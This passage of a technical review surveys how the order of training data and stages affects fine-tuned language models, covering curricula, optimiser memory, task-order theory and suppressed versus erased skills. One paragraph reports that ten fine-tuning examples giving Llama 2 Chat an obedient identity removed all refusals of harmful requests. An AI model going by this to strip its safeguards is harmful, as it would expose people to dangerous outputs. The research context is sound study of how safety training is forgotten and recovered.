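In Jia and colleagues' experiments, ordering problems by difficulty sometimes beat random order and sometimes did worse. They tried eight such orders, using four measures of difficulty, each from easy to hard and from hard to easy. All eight beat random order for Gemma on ASDiv, a set of simple word problems, but did worse for Mistral on MATH. These scores fit the paper's cautious conclusion, that no single curriculum is best everywhere, better than its claim that ordering by difficulty consistently beats random order.

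*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) reports a similar result for artificial reasoning problems that combine simple steps. With the amount of training held constant, going from easy to hard had no consistent advantage over random sampling, in either supervised tuning or reinforcement learning. Order might still affect how stable training is. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), where models learned to write code for neural networks, the only random order of training stages tested matched the curriculum's best score at most stages but gave less stable results between passes.

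### Curricula that follow the model

Problems that are hard for a model at the start of training may be easy later. Li and colleagues' method, CAMPUS, therefore updates its curriculum as the model learns:

1. Sort the data from easy to hard in four ways: by length, by variety of vocabulary, by the model's loss, and by a score from a separate network that learns to distinguish data the model has trained on from new data.
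2. Take the next batch from each of the four lists and measure how well the model predicts it.
3. Train on the batch that the model predicts best.
4. Re-sort the lists that depend on the model's current state, then repeat.

On LLaMA 7B, CAMPUS averaged 36.9 across maths, code and chat, compared with 35.3 for random order. More than two thirds of this gain came from the chat score, which another language model assigned and the researchers multiplied by ten before averaging. The maths score rose by 0.8 points, and the model solved one more HumanEval problem. On the two smallest BLOOMZ models, CAMPUS scored lower on maths than random order did.

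Most of the benefit seems to come from the learned difficulty score. Sorting by that score alone gave an average of 36.8, while sorting by length, vocabulary or loss alone gave between 35.1 and 35.5, about the same as random order. The full method took 54 hours of training instead of 47, so a developer would have to compare it with other uses of the extra seven hours.

### Order and the learning rate

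The effect of order can also depend on the learning-rate schedule, as Chen (2026) found in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*. Chen tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the same problems written in two incompatible conventions, A and B, using ten orders that ranged from alternating conventions at every step to finishing all of A before starting B. Chen then measured the share of answers that used one of the two conventions.

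With a cosine learning rate, which shrinks during training, nine of the orders gave shares between 0.41 and 0.49, and only complete separation fell outside that range, at 0.87. With a constant learning rate, the shares for eight of the interleaved orders spanned 0.22 instead of 0.04, and the model favored one side more as the blocks got longer. Two studies could therefore reach different conclusions about whether order matters just because they used different learning rate schedules.

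The order of the data mainly affected which convention the model used, not how many problems it could solve. Across twelve arrangements, one convention's share of the answers ranged from 0.04 to 0.87, while the sum of the accuracies under the two conventions varied by less than 10%. The measured effect of order would therefore be large if a test accepted only one convention, but almost zero if it accepted both.

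Naming the convention in the prompt removed nearly all of the effect. This suggests that clear instructions can keep conflicting datasets from interfering with each other, though ordinary instruction data rarely has conflicts this clear. Completely separating the conventions had a large effect in Qwen3-8B-Base too, but the results for the interleaved orders didn't meet the criterion Chen had set in advance.

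### A small-model study that favours separate stages

In *CLASS-IT*, Capone, Bondielli and Lenci (2025) found that models tuned on two datasets one after the other, in either order, did better overall than models tuned on a mixture of the two. They trained models with 100 and 140 million parameters on about 91 million words, then tuned them on telephone conversations and on questions and answers about Simple Wikipedia articles. Because the tests were very different, they combined the results by measuring how far each model's score was above or below the average of all the models.

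The advantage is less clear in the separate results. When the researchers tuned each model again on the test task, the mixture had the highest median, but the sequential models were close behind and more consistent. The zero-shot tests showed no clear pattern, and the best model had trained only on the questions and answers.

A 7-billion-parameter model may well give a different result. The models tested here had a fiftieth to a seventieth as many parameters, were pre-trained on far less text, and went through the instruction data ten times. Most importantly, the tests measured skills such as grammar, word formation and tracking objects through a story. They did not measure instruction following, so mixing could be better or worse for it without affecting these scores.

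### The order of subjects in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning differs from instruction tuning, so its results may not apply to it. The studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program or reward model scores them. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all the answers are wrong, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from that question.

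This gives easy questions a purpose they don't have in supervised tuning, where every example comes with a correct answer to imitate. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that an easy-to-hard schedule with 3,580 hard examples gave better results on a block-stacking puzzle than training on 12,800 hard examples alone. But that comparison is stronger evidence for including easier examples than for putting them first.

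In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths and science in both orders. Maths followed by science gave 83.3% on maths and 40.8% on science. The reverse order was worse on both, at 77.8% and 25.4%. They then added logic puzzles and tried all six orders as well as a mixture. The table shows some of the results, with three separate models in the first row.

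| Training | Maths | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subject per model | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
| Logic, maths, science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Maths, science, logic | 82.8 | 38.0 | 75.9 |
| Science, maths, logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |

Mixing had the highest average in this experiment and in a second one that replaced logic with other puzzles. It was also best for every subject except maths.

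Part of the order effect may come from answer format. The science test has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The model scored only about 10% at the start of training, so it must often have failed to choose an option. Training on maths after science lowered the science score to about 25%. Yang and colleagues did not determine the cause, and they tested only one model.

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on chat and maths in both orders. Chat first was slightly better on average, although the model lost much of its chat skill during the maths stage. Its final maths score was only 1.3 points below that of a maths specialist. When maths came first, the model learned less from the chat stage and ended 9.6 points below a model trained only on chat.

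Cai and colleagues call this reduced ability to learn "rigidity". They suggest that maths training makes the model's outputs less varied, so it has fewer different answers to explore in the next stage. Mixing didn't solve the problem in their experiments, where even a mixture with 90% maths data gave a lower maths score than training on maths alone.

Staging can also help too little to be worthwhile. *Falcon-H1R* (Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model whose developers tried several kinds of reinforcement learning after supervised tuning. Training on maths and then code gave an average score of 71.3 on tests of maths, code and science, compared with 71.0 for maths alone and 69.4 for a mixture of maths and code. The extra code stage needed more computing and lowered the average on a wider set of benchmarks, so the developers used only maths in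 the final model's reinforcement learning.

### Why the order of training methods matters

The order of training stages generally affects the result, because each stage's updates depend on the weights it starts from. In mathematical terms, the stages don't commute. Adding 3 and doubling don't commute either. Starting from 10, adding first gives 26, while doubling first gives 23.

*Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. It studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base and the teacher was Qwen3-14B. The scores below are averages over seven maths and science tests.

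Without preparation, the student's accuracy peaked at 33.6% during distillation and then declined. A short round of supervised tuning on the teacher's correct answers raised the peak to 35.4% and prevented the decline. Reinforcement learning before distillation gave the student a much higher starting accuracy, 38.5%, but distillation then lowered it to 28.4%. As its accuracy fell, the student's predictions still moved closer to those of the teacher, which scored about 42%.

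Students trained by distillation gained more from later reinforcement learning than students trained by supervised tuning, although both groups started from similar accuracy. The two stage orders weren't exact reversals of each other, because the preparatory and final stages used different maths datasets. All the stage-order experiments also used Qwen3 models.

The model that scores highest after one training stage is not always the best starting point for the next. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models with higher accuracy after supervised tuning ended up weaker after identical reinforcement learning. To separate each stage's effect from those of earlier stages, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) applies DPO and reinforcement learning after supervised tuning, in both orders.

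The training method also affects how much a later stage damages earlier skills. In *ACLArena* (2026), which trains agents in several stages, sequential reinforcement learning did well across subjects. A self-distillation method raised the score on a search task from 25.0 to 38.0 but lowered the score on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, from 84.8 to 53.6.

### What developers do now

The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes supervised tuning as establishing a broad range of useful behaviour, which later stages refine. Developers often use a single mixed stage for a model that needs many skills. For Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2, Yang and colleagues mixed maths, code, science, conversation, safety and agent data, and found that performance peaked after about one and a half passes through the data. Falcon-H1R's developers also used one mixture, but adjusted how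 often the model saw each kind of problem, rather than when. They gave hard problems up to 1.75 times the normal weight and easy ones half or less. Olmo 3 Instruct is an exception because it had two rounds of instruction tuning.

Mixing the data in one stage is a sensible default given the evidence. It preserved maths better than separate stages in all eight of the LLaMA and BLOOMZ comparisons, and replaying a little specialist data recovered part of the lost ability in every case. These results come from old models and three similar datasets, but they are much more consistent than the results on ordering by difficulty, where the best order changes with the model, the test and the definition of "hard". The evidence for training on maths before science comes from a single 4-billion-parameter model.

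In reinforcement learning, developers still choose the order of tasks deliberately. Nemotron-Cascade 2 says that the best order depends on how the model behaves, and it changes the order used for its predecessor. It now trains on checkable instructions first because this training can lower human-preference scores, while later preference training hardly affects instruction following. It combines subjects when they don't appear to conflict, as with multiple-choice science questions, tool use and structured output.

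Careful ordering did not prevent every loss of skill, so the team added a distillation stage partway through the sequence to recover lost skills. For maths, the teacher was the checkpoint from the end of supervised tuning, before any reinforcement learning.

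## Mathematical accounts of why order matters

Order matters for individual training steps as well as for whole stages. The simplest case is one step on task A and one on task B.

### Two steps in either order

A task's gradient describes how fast its loss rises as each weight increases. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, η, and subtracts the result from the weights. For tasks A and B, g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting weights θ₀, and H_A and H_B are the matrices (Hessians) that describe how each gradient changes as the weights change.

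A step on A moves the weights by −ηg_A. This changes B's gradient from g_B to about g_B − ηH_B g_A. The two orders therefore end at

θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

θ_BA ≈ θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B

The terms in η are identical, so the difference between the two orders is about η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), which is second-order in the learning rate.

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, that starts at 0 and takes one gradient step on each of two tasks. Task A has the loss ½(θ − 1)² and task B has the loss 1.5(θ + 1)². With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight ends at −0.23 if A comes first and −0.17 if B does, a difference of 0.06. With a learning rate of 0.01, it ends at −0.0203 or −0.0197, a difference of 0.0006. Making the steps about ten times smaller made the effect of order a hundred times smaller.

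If this difference were zero everywhere for every pair of tasks, only the amount of training on each task would matter. Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya (2025), in *Commute Your Domains*, point out that forgetting is a reason to expect order to matter too.

The formula can also predict which order is better for a third task. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, multiplies the difference by the third task's gradient, and the sign of the result gives the order with the lower loss. On categories of instructions from the Dolly dataset, this prediction was right for Qwen2.5 1.5B in 98.1% of 480 cases when the model took one step per task. With 20 steps per task, it was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

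Sweeney tuned Llama 3.2 1B on different kinds of ordinary text, training only two weight matrices in the last layer. Prediction accuracy was 81.5% at 20 steps per task and 65.3% at 50. With AdamW, the optimiser that most developers use for language models, accuracy at 20 steps was only 57.1%. A correct prediction also doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to matter.

### Optimisers with memory

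AdamW does worse here partly because its updates depend on a memory of past gradients. It keeps a running average of the gradients, called momentum, and another of their squares, which it uses to scale the step for each weight. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that this kind of memory generally makes the effect of order first-order in the learning rate.

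Momentum alone is enough to make order matter. Suppose the optimiser multiplies its running average by 0.9 at each step, adds 0.1 times the new gradient and moves the weights by the learning rate η times the result. Over four steps, the first gradient contributes with weight 0.1 to the first step, 0.09 to the second, 0.081 to the third and 0.073 to the fourth, or about 0.34 in total. The second gradient contributes to only three steps and has a total weight of 0.27, while the third has 0.19 and the fourth 0.10. In general, with a decay factor β (here 0.9) and K steps, the gradient at position r has total weight 1 − β^(K − r + 1).

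If the order is A, A, B, B, task A's gradients have a combined weight of 0.615 and task B's have 0.290. Reversing the order swaps these totals. The final parameters under the two orders then differ by about 0.325η(g_B − g_A), which shrinks only in proportion to the learning rate. In plain gradient descent, every gradient has a weight of 1 and this term disappears.

Sweeney checked the prediction by tuning Pythia 1B and Llama 3.2 1B with LoRA at several learning rates. The difference between two orders grew roughly with the square of the learning rate under plain gradient descent, but with about the 0.9 power under AdamW. Adding only momentum to plain gradient descent lowered the exponent in Pythia from 1.99 to 1.00. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026, *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD*) also found that optimiser memory makes results depend on order in image models, and that resetting it between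 datasets removes this effect.

The four-step calculation treats the gradients as fixed, although they change as the weights move. Sweeney's estimate of the correction was smaller than the first-order effect in only 65 of 192 measurements over windows of 16 to 64 steps. The first-order term shows that order can matter more than the two-step formula implies, but it often can't predict the result by itself.

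### Why recent tasks still have more influence

In the four-step example, the earliest data has the most weight, whereas in long runs models usually forget the earliest tasks. These findings are compatible because the example ends before the optimiser has applied most of the last gradient. If training continues, later steps apply the rest. A gradient has had 99% of its full effect after 44 steps, so in a run of thousands of steps, momentum gives nearly all gradients almost equal weight.

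The fixed-gradient calculation leaves out other causes of forgetting over a long run. Training on later tasks moves the weights away from values that suited earlier ones. AdamW also usually shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay), which gradually weakens the effect of old updates.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, studied this in the pre-training of models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They measured the finished model's loss on its training data and plotted it against when in training the model saw that data. The model did little better on early batches than on unseen text. The shape of the curve depended mainly on weight decay and the learning-rate schedule, and removing momentum hardly changed it.

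Important data was sometimes best placed before the very end of training, because the learning rate at the end may be too low for the data to have much effect. When the learning rate dropped sharply after 70% of training, code data was most useful just before the drop.

Weight decay probably matters less in instruction tuning. It fades old updates over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, that is 100,000 steps, while one pass through He and colleagues' largest dataset takes about 4,600. Interference from later tasks is the more likely cause of forgetting in such short runs.

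### How much a single shuffle can change

Even when developers mix all their data, the random shuffle puts it in a particular order. To see how much that order matters, Sweeney tuned Llama 3.2 1B with LoRA on two mixes of maths and code, one split 50/50 and the other 70/30. Each mix had 25 runs of 512 AdamW steps, with a different shuffle each time. Comparing every run on one mix with every run on the other gives 625 pairs. In the table, a reversal is a pair in which the run on the mix with the lower average loss had the higher loss.

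| Learning rate | Gap between average losses | Standard deviation across shuffles | Reversals | Shuffles needed per mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.0016 | 0.0011 | 16.5% | 8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 | 33.0% | 65 |
| 0.0002 | 0.0013 | 0.0042 | 43.7% | 174 |

The last column uses Sweeney's formula to estimate how many shuffles each mix needs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. The number is about 15.7(σ/Δ)², where σ is the standard deviation and Δ is the gap. At the highest learning rate, 25 shuffles per mix were too few to show which mix was better. The average gap was about as large as its standard error, and it favoured the opposite mix from the other two rows.

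The reversal rates are high partly because the two mixes were almost equally good, and a larger gap would rarely reverse. The 625 pairs reuse the same 50 runs, so they are not independent. The test included no runs without optimiser memory, so it measures the total effect of shuffling rather than the part that memory causes.

Comparing a curriculum with one random order has the same problem, because the random order is a single draw. Shuffle noise is unlikely to explain a loss as large as the 16 points that Dong and colleagues found in maths when they trained on datasets in turn. It could more easily explain a difference of a point or less between two curricula with one run each. Repeating the random baseline with several shuffles would show how much of such a difference is chance.

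A deliberate order can also have a larger effect than an accidental one. When each stretch of training is shuffled separately, the order effects partly cancel, and their typical total grows with the square root of the number of stretches. If every stretch uses the same order, the effects add up. As long as the first-order approximation holds, the total over 100 stretches is about 10 times the effect of one stretch with separate shuffles, and about 100 times with the same order throughout.

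### From least to most typical, with unlike neighbours

The formulas so far describe a few training steps on two tasks. Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, ask which order is best for many tasks when the model is trained on each one until its loss stops falling. They study a linear model, which multiplies its input by a single weight matrix. Learning a task replaces the part of the matrix that acts on that task's inputs and leaves the rest unchanged, so a new task overwrites an old one where their inputs overlap.

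Averaged over randomly generated tasks, the final error depends on how similar each pair of tasks is and where the two come in the sequence. When all the similarities are close to their average, Li and Hiratani can split the effect of order into two factors:

- **Position in the whole sequence.** Similarity between two early tasks does more harm, or less good, than similarity between two late ones. This favours starting with the least typical task and ending with the one most like all the others.
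- **Distance between the two tasks.** Similarity helps more when the tasks are far apart in the sequence. This favours putting unlike tasks next to each other.

In one example with seven tasks, making the first and second tasks more alike raised the final error, while making the first and last more alike lowered it. This may be because training on a similar task at the end restores some of what the tasks in between overwrote.

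Five tasks, A to E, formed a chain, each most similar to its neighbors. Learning them in alphabetical order was among the worst choices. Two of the best orders were A, E, C, D, B and A, C, E, D, B, which start at one end of the chain and then jump around. The worst of the 120 possible orders had about seven times the error of the best.

Li and Hiratani also tested both rules on small image classifiers. They divided images of clothes, animals and objects from three standard datasets into sets of five two-way classification tasks. They estimated how similar two tasks were by training a network on each and testing it on the other. Ordering tasks from least to most typical beat the reverse order and the average random order on all three datasets, and so did placing unlike tasks next to each other. Choosing an order this way requires training one network per task instead of trying every order.

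### Where greedy ordering fails

Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, criticise the random task model behind these rules as too restrictive. Their own analysis allows any input data but assumes that one set of weights can solve every task perfectly. Training on a task then moves the weights to the nearest point that solves it, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

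(new distance)² = (old distance)² − (length of the step)²

where distance means distance from a solution to all the tasks. If the weights are 10 units away, a task that moves them by 6 leaves them 8 away, and one that moves them by 8 leaves them 6 away. A greedy order therefore always picks the remaining task that requires the longest step. A simpler version picks the task with the highest current error. Both tend to put unlike tasks next to each other.

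Greedy orders reduced the average error faster than random ones on 50 artificial regression tasks. They also did better on 50 image classification tasks, where Tsipory and colleagues trained a linear classifier on top of a fixed network. The highest-error version of the greedy order still worked when the researchers estimated the errors from 1% of the data.

But they also constructed sets of tasks on which both greedy rules fail badly. No matter how many tasks such a set contains, the model keeps forgetting what it has learned, and the final error stays close to or above one eighth on a scale where the maximum is 1. For random orders, mathematicians have proved that the expected error after k tasks is at most 13/√k, which approaches zero as k grows. That guarantee falls below one eighth only after about 10,800 tasks, so the failure shows what can happen in the worst case more than what to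 expect from an ordinary sequence of five or ten tasks.

Letting the greedy rule return to earlier tasks prevents the failure, as does starting with a greedy order and switching to a random one when the steps become short. In experiments, this hybrid order did better than a random order but worse than a fully greedy one.

The advice to separate similar tasks may also depend on how long a model trains on each task. Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, trained small networks on six image tasks, with only one pass through each task's data. Two of the tasks were similar, and when they moved the second from right after the first to the end of the sequence, average accuracy fell from 75.4% to 73.6% on one dataset and from 23.6% to 21.7% on another. Their theory favours separating similar tasks in some conditions and grouping them in others. But it gives only upper limits on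 forgetting, and an order with a smaller upper limit doesn't necessarily cause less forgetting, so the experiment is the better evidence.

### How far the assumptions hold for instruction data

None of the work on ordering many tasks by similarity tested language models. Language models are not linear, but a large network can behave approximately like a linear model if its weights move very little, so the theory is more plausible for light tuning than for long runs that change the weights a lot. Li and Hiratani, like Tsipory and colleagues, assume that the model fully learns each task before moving to the next. Instruction tuning often makes only one to three passes through the data, which is closer to the experiment where grouping similar tasks worked better.

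The assumption that one set of weights can solve every task may fail when datasets require different answers to similar prompts, as with the two incompatible conventions in Chen's experiment.

Similarity is also hard to measure for instruction data, because a low score on another task may reflect only a difference in answer format. Estimating it requires data from every task in advance, and a developer who has that can usually mix the datasets instead. Task order matters more to a developer who can't train on all the tasks together but can choose which comes next. Han and colleagues tested six orders of maths, medicine and code, but they didn't measure how similar the tasks were, so we can't tell from their results which rule such a developer should follow.

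Finally, all three theories of task order assume that weights start at zero, and they measure error only on the tasks in the sequence. An order that is best by this measure could still damage skills from pre-training.

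## Small controlled models: is a lost skill erased or suppressed?

Benchmark scores alone can't show whether tuning has erased a skill or only suppressed it. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) in which a different prompt restored capabilities that language models seemed to have lost. Adding or subtracting function vectors also partly restored such capabilities.

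Recoveries like these are hard to interpret in a released model, because outsiders rarely know exactly what it learned. If a few examples bring a skill back, the model may have kept the skill or learned it again from the examples. Researchers therefore train small models from scratch on invented facts, rules and tasks. They then know all of the model's training data, can keep the test answers out of the recovery data, and can compare the model with one that never had the skill.

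### Invented biographies

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained a model in three stages:

1. The model read biographies of 100,000 people.
2. It learned to answer questions about people from those biographies (Task 0). This stage taught it a question format but no new facts.
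3. It learned to answer the same kinds of question about 20,000 new people (Task 1), so it had to learn their details too.

Accuracy on Task 0 dropped from nearly 100% to around 10% within the first 150 of Task 1's 62,500 steps. To test whether the model still held the facts, Zheng and colleagues copied it at many points in training, trained each copy for one pass on half of the Task 0 questions, and tested it on the other half. A model that had lost the facts would have failed, because the questions it was retrained on didn't contain the answers to the test questions. After retraining, accuracy on the test questions was nearly 100% for the copy taken at step 150 and 96% for the copy taken at the end of Task 1.

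They call it spurious forgetting when performance falls but the knowledge survives. In their account, the model loses "task alignment", the ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. The test is good evidence that the facts survived, but it doesn't show that they are easy to bring back, because the half of Task 0 it used covers tens of thousands of people.

A second experiment used far less data. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then raised the rate to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the original training survived, because ten refusals might also be enough to teach a model to refuse from scratch.

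Zheng and colleagues traced the early drop to changes in the model's weights. The first 150 steps of Task 1 training moved the weights along nearly the same directions as Task 0 training had, apparently undoing its effect. Later steps moved them in very different directions, especially in the lower layers, so the researchers froze those layers and the table that turns tokens into vectors. With seven layers frozen, and training stopped once Task 1 accuracy passed 99%, Task 0 accuracy was 44% instead of 11%. Mixing in 20% of the old data kept it at 77%, so the model with frozen layers was still unable to use much of the Task 0 knowledge that had survived.

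Freezing layers also makes new facts harder to learn. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, freezing the bottom three layers raised the average score from 47.4 to 53.2 when the model trained on eight tasks in turn, but lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 53.8% when it had to learn a series of edited facts.

### A thin layer over an old skill

An earlier experiment shows what a suppressed skill can look like inside a network. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained small transformers to count how often a letter occurs in a string. In one version, nearly all the counting examples in pre-training were for the letter *a*. They then tuned the model to count *b*, using strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*.

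The model could get these right by counting *a* and adding one, and it seems to have learned to do that, since it did badly on strings without the pattern. After tuning with a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count *a* and lowered its accuracy on *b*. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition on top of an old skill a "wrapper". They chose the neurons by how much removing them helped with counting *a*, but removing so few neurons is unlikely to create a counting skill that wasn't there. Tuning with a learning rate ten times higher changed the old skill more deeply in some cases.

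The researchers also trained models to write children's stories with features such as a plot twist, then tuned them to avoid twists. In one comparison, a tuned model and a control that had never seen twists in pre-training each produced twists in 12% of stories. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the rates were 56% and 31%. After 3,000 steps the control had caught up, at 81% to 75%. Nearly all these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on only about 16 stories, but the faster start is consistent across the tuned models.

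### Fast suppression and slow erosion

If a suppressed skill survives at first, the next question is how long it lasts. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured this with an invented grammar. (This is Yilin Luo's group, not the one that tuned BLOOMZ on five writing tasks.)

Each sequence in the grammar starts from one hidden symbol. A rule replaces it with two symbols, further rules replace each of those with two more, and after four levels there are 16 visible tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol has six interchangeable rules, rather like six ways of wording the same idea. The researchers trained a 12.6-million-parameter transformer on the full grammar, then tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six. They tracked the deleted rules in three ways:

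- **Output:** how often the model's own sequences use a deleted rule.
- **Representation:** how similar the model's internal state stays when a deleted rule replaces an equivalent kept one in the input.
- **Prediction:** how well the model continues a text that contains deleted rules, when the correct continuation uses only kept ones.

The share of deleted rules in the output soon fell from half to almost zero. Meanwhile, the internal states barely changed, and the model could still use deleted rules in its input to predict what came next. Both abilities declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

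Rules at the lowest level disappeared from the output first. The time to suppress rules at level ℓ grew roughly as r^(ℓ/2), where r is the number of rules kept per symbol. With three rules kept, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below. During pre-training, each level had taken about six times as long to learn as the previous one. Luo and colleagues think tuning is faster because it reuses representations that pre-training had to build. Their derivation of the formula is sound only for the lowest level, and they say it is an open problem why the formula works for the others.

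### Why the learning rate matters twice

Suppression and erosion depend differently on the learning rate, η. The researchers used the optimiser Adam, which makes every update to a weight roughly the same size, about η. If the updates keep pointing the same way, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If they point randomly back and forth, the movements partly cancel and the distance is only about η√t. The time needed to travel a distance D is therefore

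t ≈ D/η for steady movement, and t ≈ (D/η)² for random movement.

Cutting the learning rate to a third makes steady movement take three times as long to cover the same distance, and random movement nine times as long. Luo and colleagues tuned the model at three learning rates and found that suppression time scaled like steady movement and erosion time like random movement. This suggests that the tuning data steadily pushes deleted rules out of the output, while random noise in the updates gradually wears away the representations. A lower learning rate therefore widens the gap between suppression time and erosion time, so a model can learn to avoid a behaviour with less damage to the underlying representations.

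The biography experiments show a similar but weaker dependence on the learning rate. When Zheng and colleagues cut it tenfold, the drop on Task 0 came about five times later, at step 1,000 instead of step 200.

To check that noise was responsible, Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The representations decayed as before. Weight decay, when strong enough, made them decay sooner, while a strong pull towards the original weights preserved them. Neither the weight decay nor the pull changed how fast the output adapted.

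When retrained on the full grammar after suppression but before erosion, the model relearned the deleted rules at the upper three levels faster than a new model learned them. After erosion, most of this advantage was gone. But relearning had already begun to slow while the representations were still intact, because longer tuning made the deleted rules less and less probable and retraining had to undo that. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that a skill has been erased. The retraining results come from a single run.

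Including deleted rules in the prompt didn't bring them back either. The model processed the prompt correctly but continued it almost entirely with kept rules. Prompting, which worked for Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, may therefore not recover every suppressed behaviour, even when the model still has the relevant representations.

### A model that stops writing French

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 34-million-parameter model trained on text that mixed English and French, then tuned on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before step 100. They also compared its internal states for normal sentences and for the same sentences with most of the words shuffled. If the two are similar, the model no longer represents the meaning of a coherent sentence. For French, the similarity began to rise sharply only after about 100 steps.

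Retraining on both languages supported this interpretation. French recovered almost immediately when retraining started from step 100, but when it started from step 1,000 or later, recovery took nearly as long as learning French did in a model that had never seen it. Tuning on French alone produced the same pattern with the languages reversed. An English–Turkish model behaved similarly, so the effect doesn't seem to require closely related languages.

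The order of events matches the grammar experiment, but the gap is much smaller. Serious damage to French began after only about a thousandth as many steps as the 100,000 used for pre-training. There is little evidence from larger models. Luo and colleagues tuned the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder to use one style of code formatting and found a similar separation only in some cases.

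### Facts that disappear and return

In the grammar experiment, the deleted rules did not return to the output while tuning continued. But Palit and colleagues found a case where lost facts came back without replay, during the same tuning that had suppressed them.

They trained a transformer on two sets of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each attribute, such as city or employer, they drew the answers for A from one half of the possible values and the answers for B from the other half. They then tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

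Recall of B barely changed at first, but recall of A fell to 12%, partly recovered as the model learned the new people, and then slowly declined. In a version of the model with feed-forward layers, which the first one lacked, recall of A fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and later declined to about 75%. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of both A and B declined slowly, with no sudden drop.

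To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler network that stores each fact as a link between a key (the question) and a value (the answer). It shows the same three phases, but only with all three of these ingredients:

- **Shared structure in the keys.** Questions about the hometowns of two people differ only in the name, so the network processes them similarly.
- **New answers concentrated in one region.** All the new answers come from the same half of the vocabulary.
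- **Normalisation.** The network rescales each internal state to a fixed length, as transformers also do.

Each key is a mixture of a part μ that all facts share and a part e that is specific to one fact:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

The specific parts are nearly perpendicular, so any two keys overlap by about α. A training step on one fact moves the internal state of every other fact in proportion to this overlap. At first, the network gives too little probability to the second half of the vocabulary on every new fact, and correcting this shared error moves every old state in the same direction. With α = 0.5 and 128 new facts, the shared error affects every state with a weight of 0.5, while the error of a single new fact affects its own state with a weight of only 1/128. The network therefore learns which half the answers are in long before it learns the individual answers.

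This common shift hides the old facts but doesn't change how the answers rank within each half. Suppose the correct answer to an old question scores 5, the other answers in its half score at most 4, and the best answer in the other half scores 3. If the shift adds 4 to every score in the other half, the model picks a wrong answer that scores 7, but the correct answer still ranks first in its own half. In the transformer without feed-forward layers, the correct answer still ranked first in its half for 86% of the facts in A when recall had fallen to 12%.

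Normalisation explains the recovery. Because each state has a fixed length, a larger shared part leaves less room for the part specific to each fact. Let s be the size of the common shift and σ the size of the specific part. Let γ_shared measure how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and γ_own do the same for the specific parts. The shift grows when

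σγ_shared − sγ_own > 0

and shrinks when this quantity is negative. Early in tuning, the specific parts point to wrong answers, so γ_own is negative and shrinking them helps. Once the network has learned the new facts, γ_own is positive, while γ_shared is close to zero because the model already favours the right half. The shift now gets in the way of the new facts too, so training reverses it and the old facts reappear. Without normalisation, the shift stays and recall never recovers.

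Meanwhile, changes specific to individual facts keep building up, and because nothing reverses them, they cause the final erosion. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common part of the change in the transformer's answer scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. Across several learning rates and batch sizes, the lowest point came anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but always when the model had learned 36% to 44% of the new facts. The recovery therefore seems to depend on how much the model has learned, not on the number of steps.

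### Removing one direction from a pre-trained model

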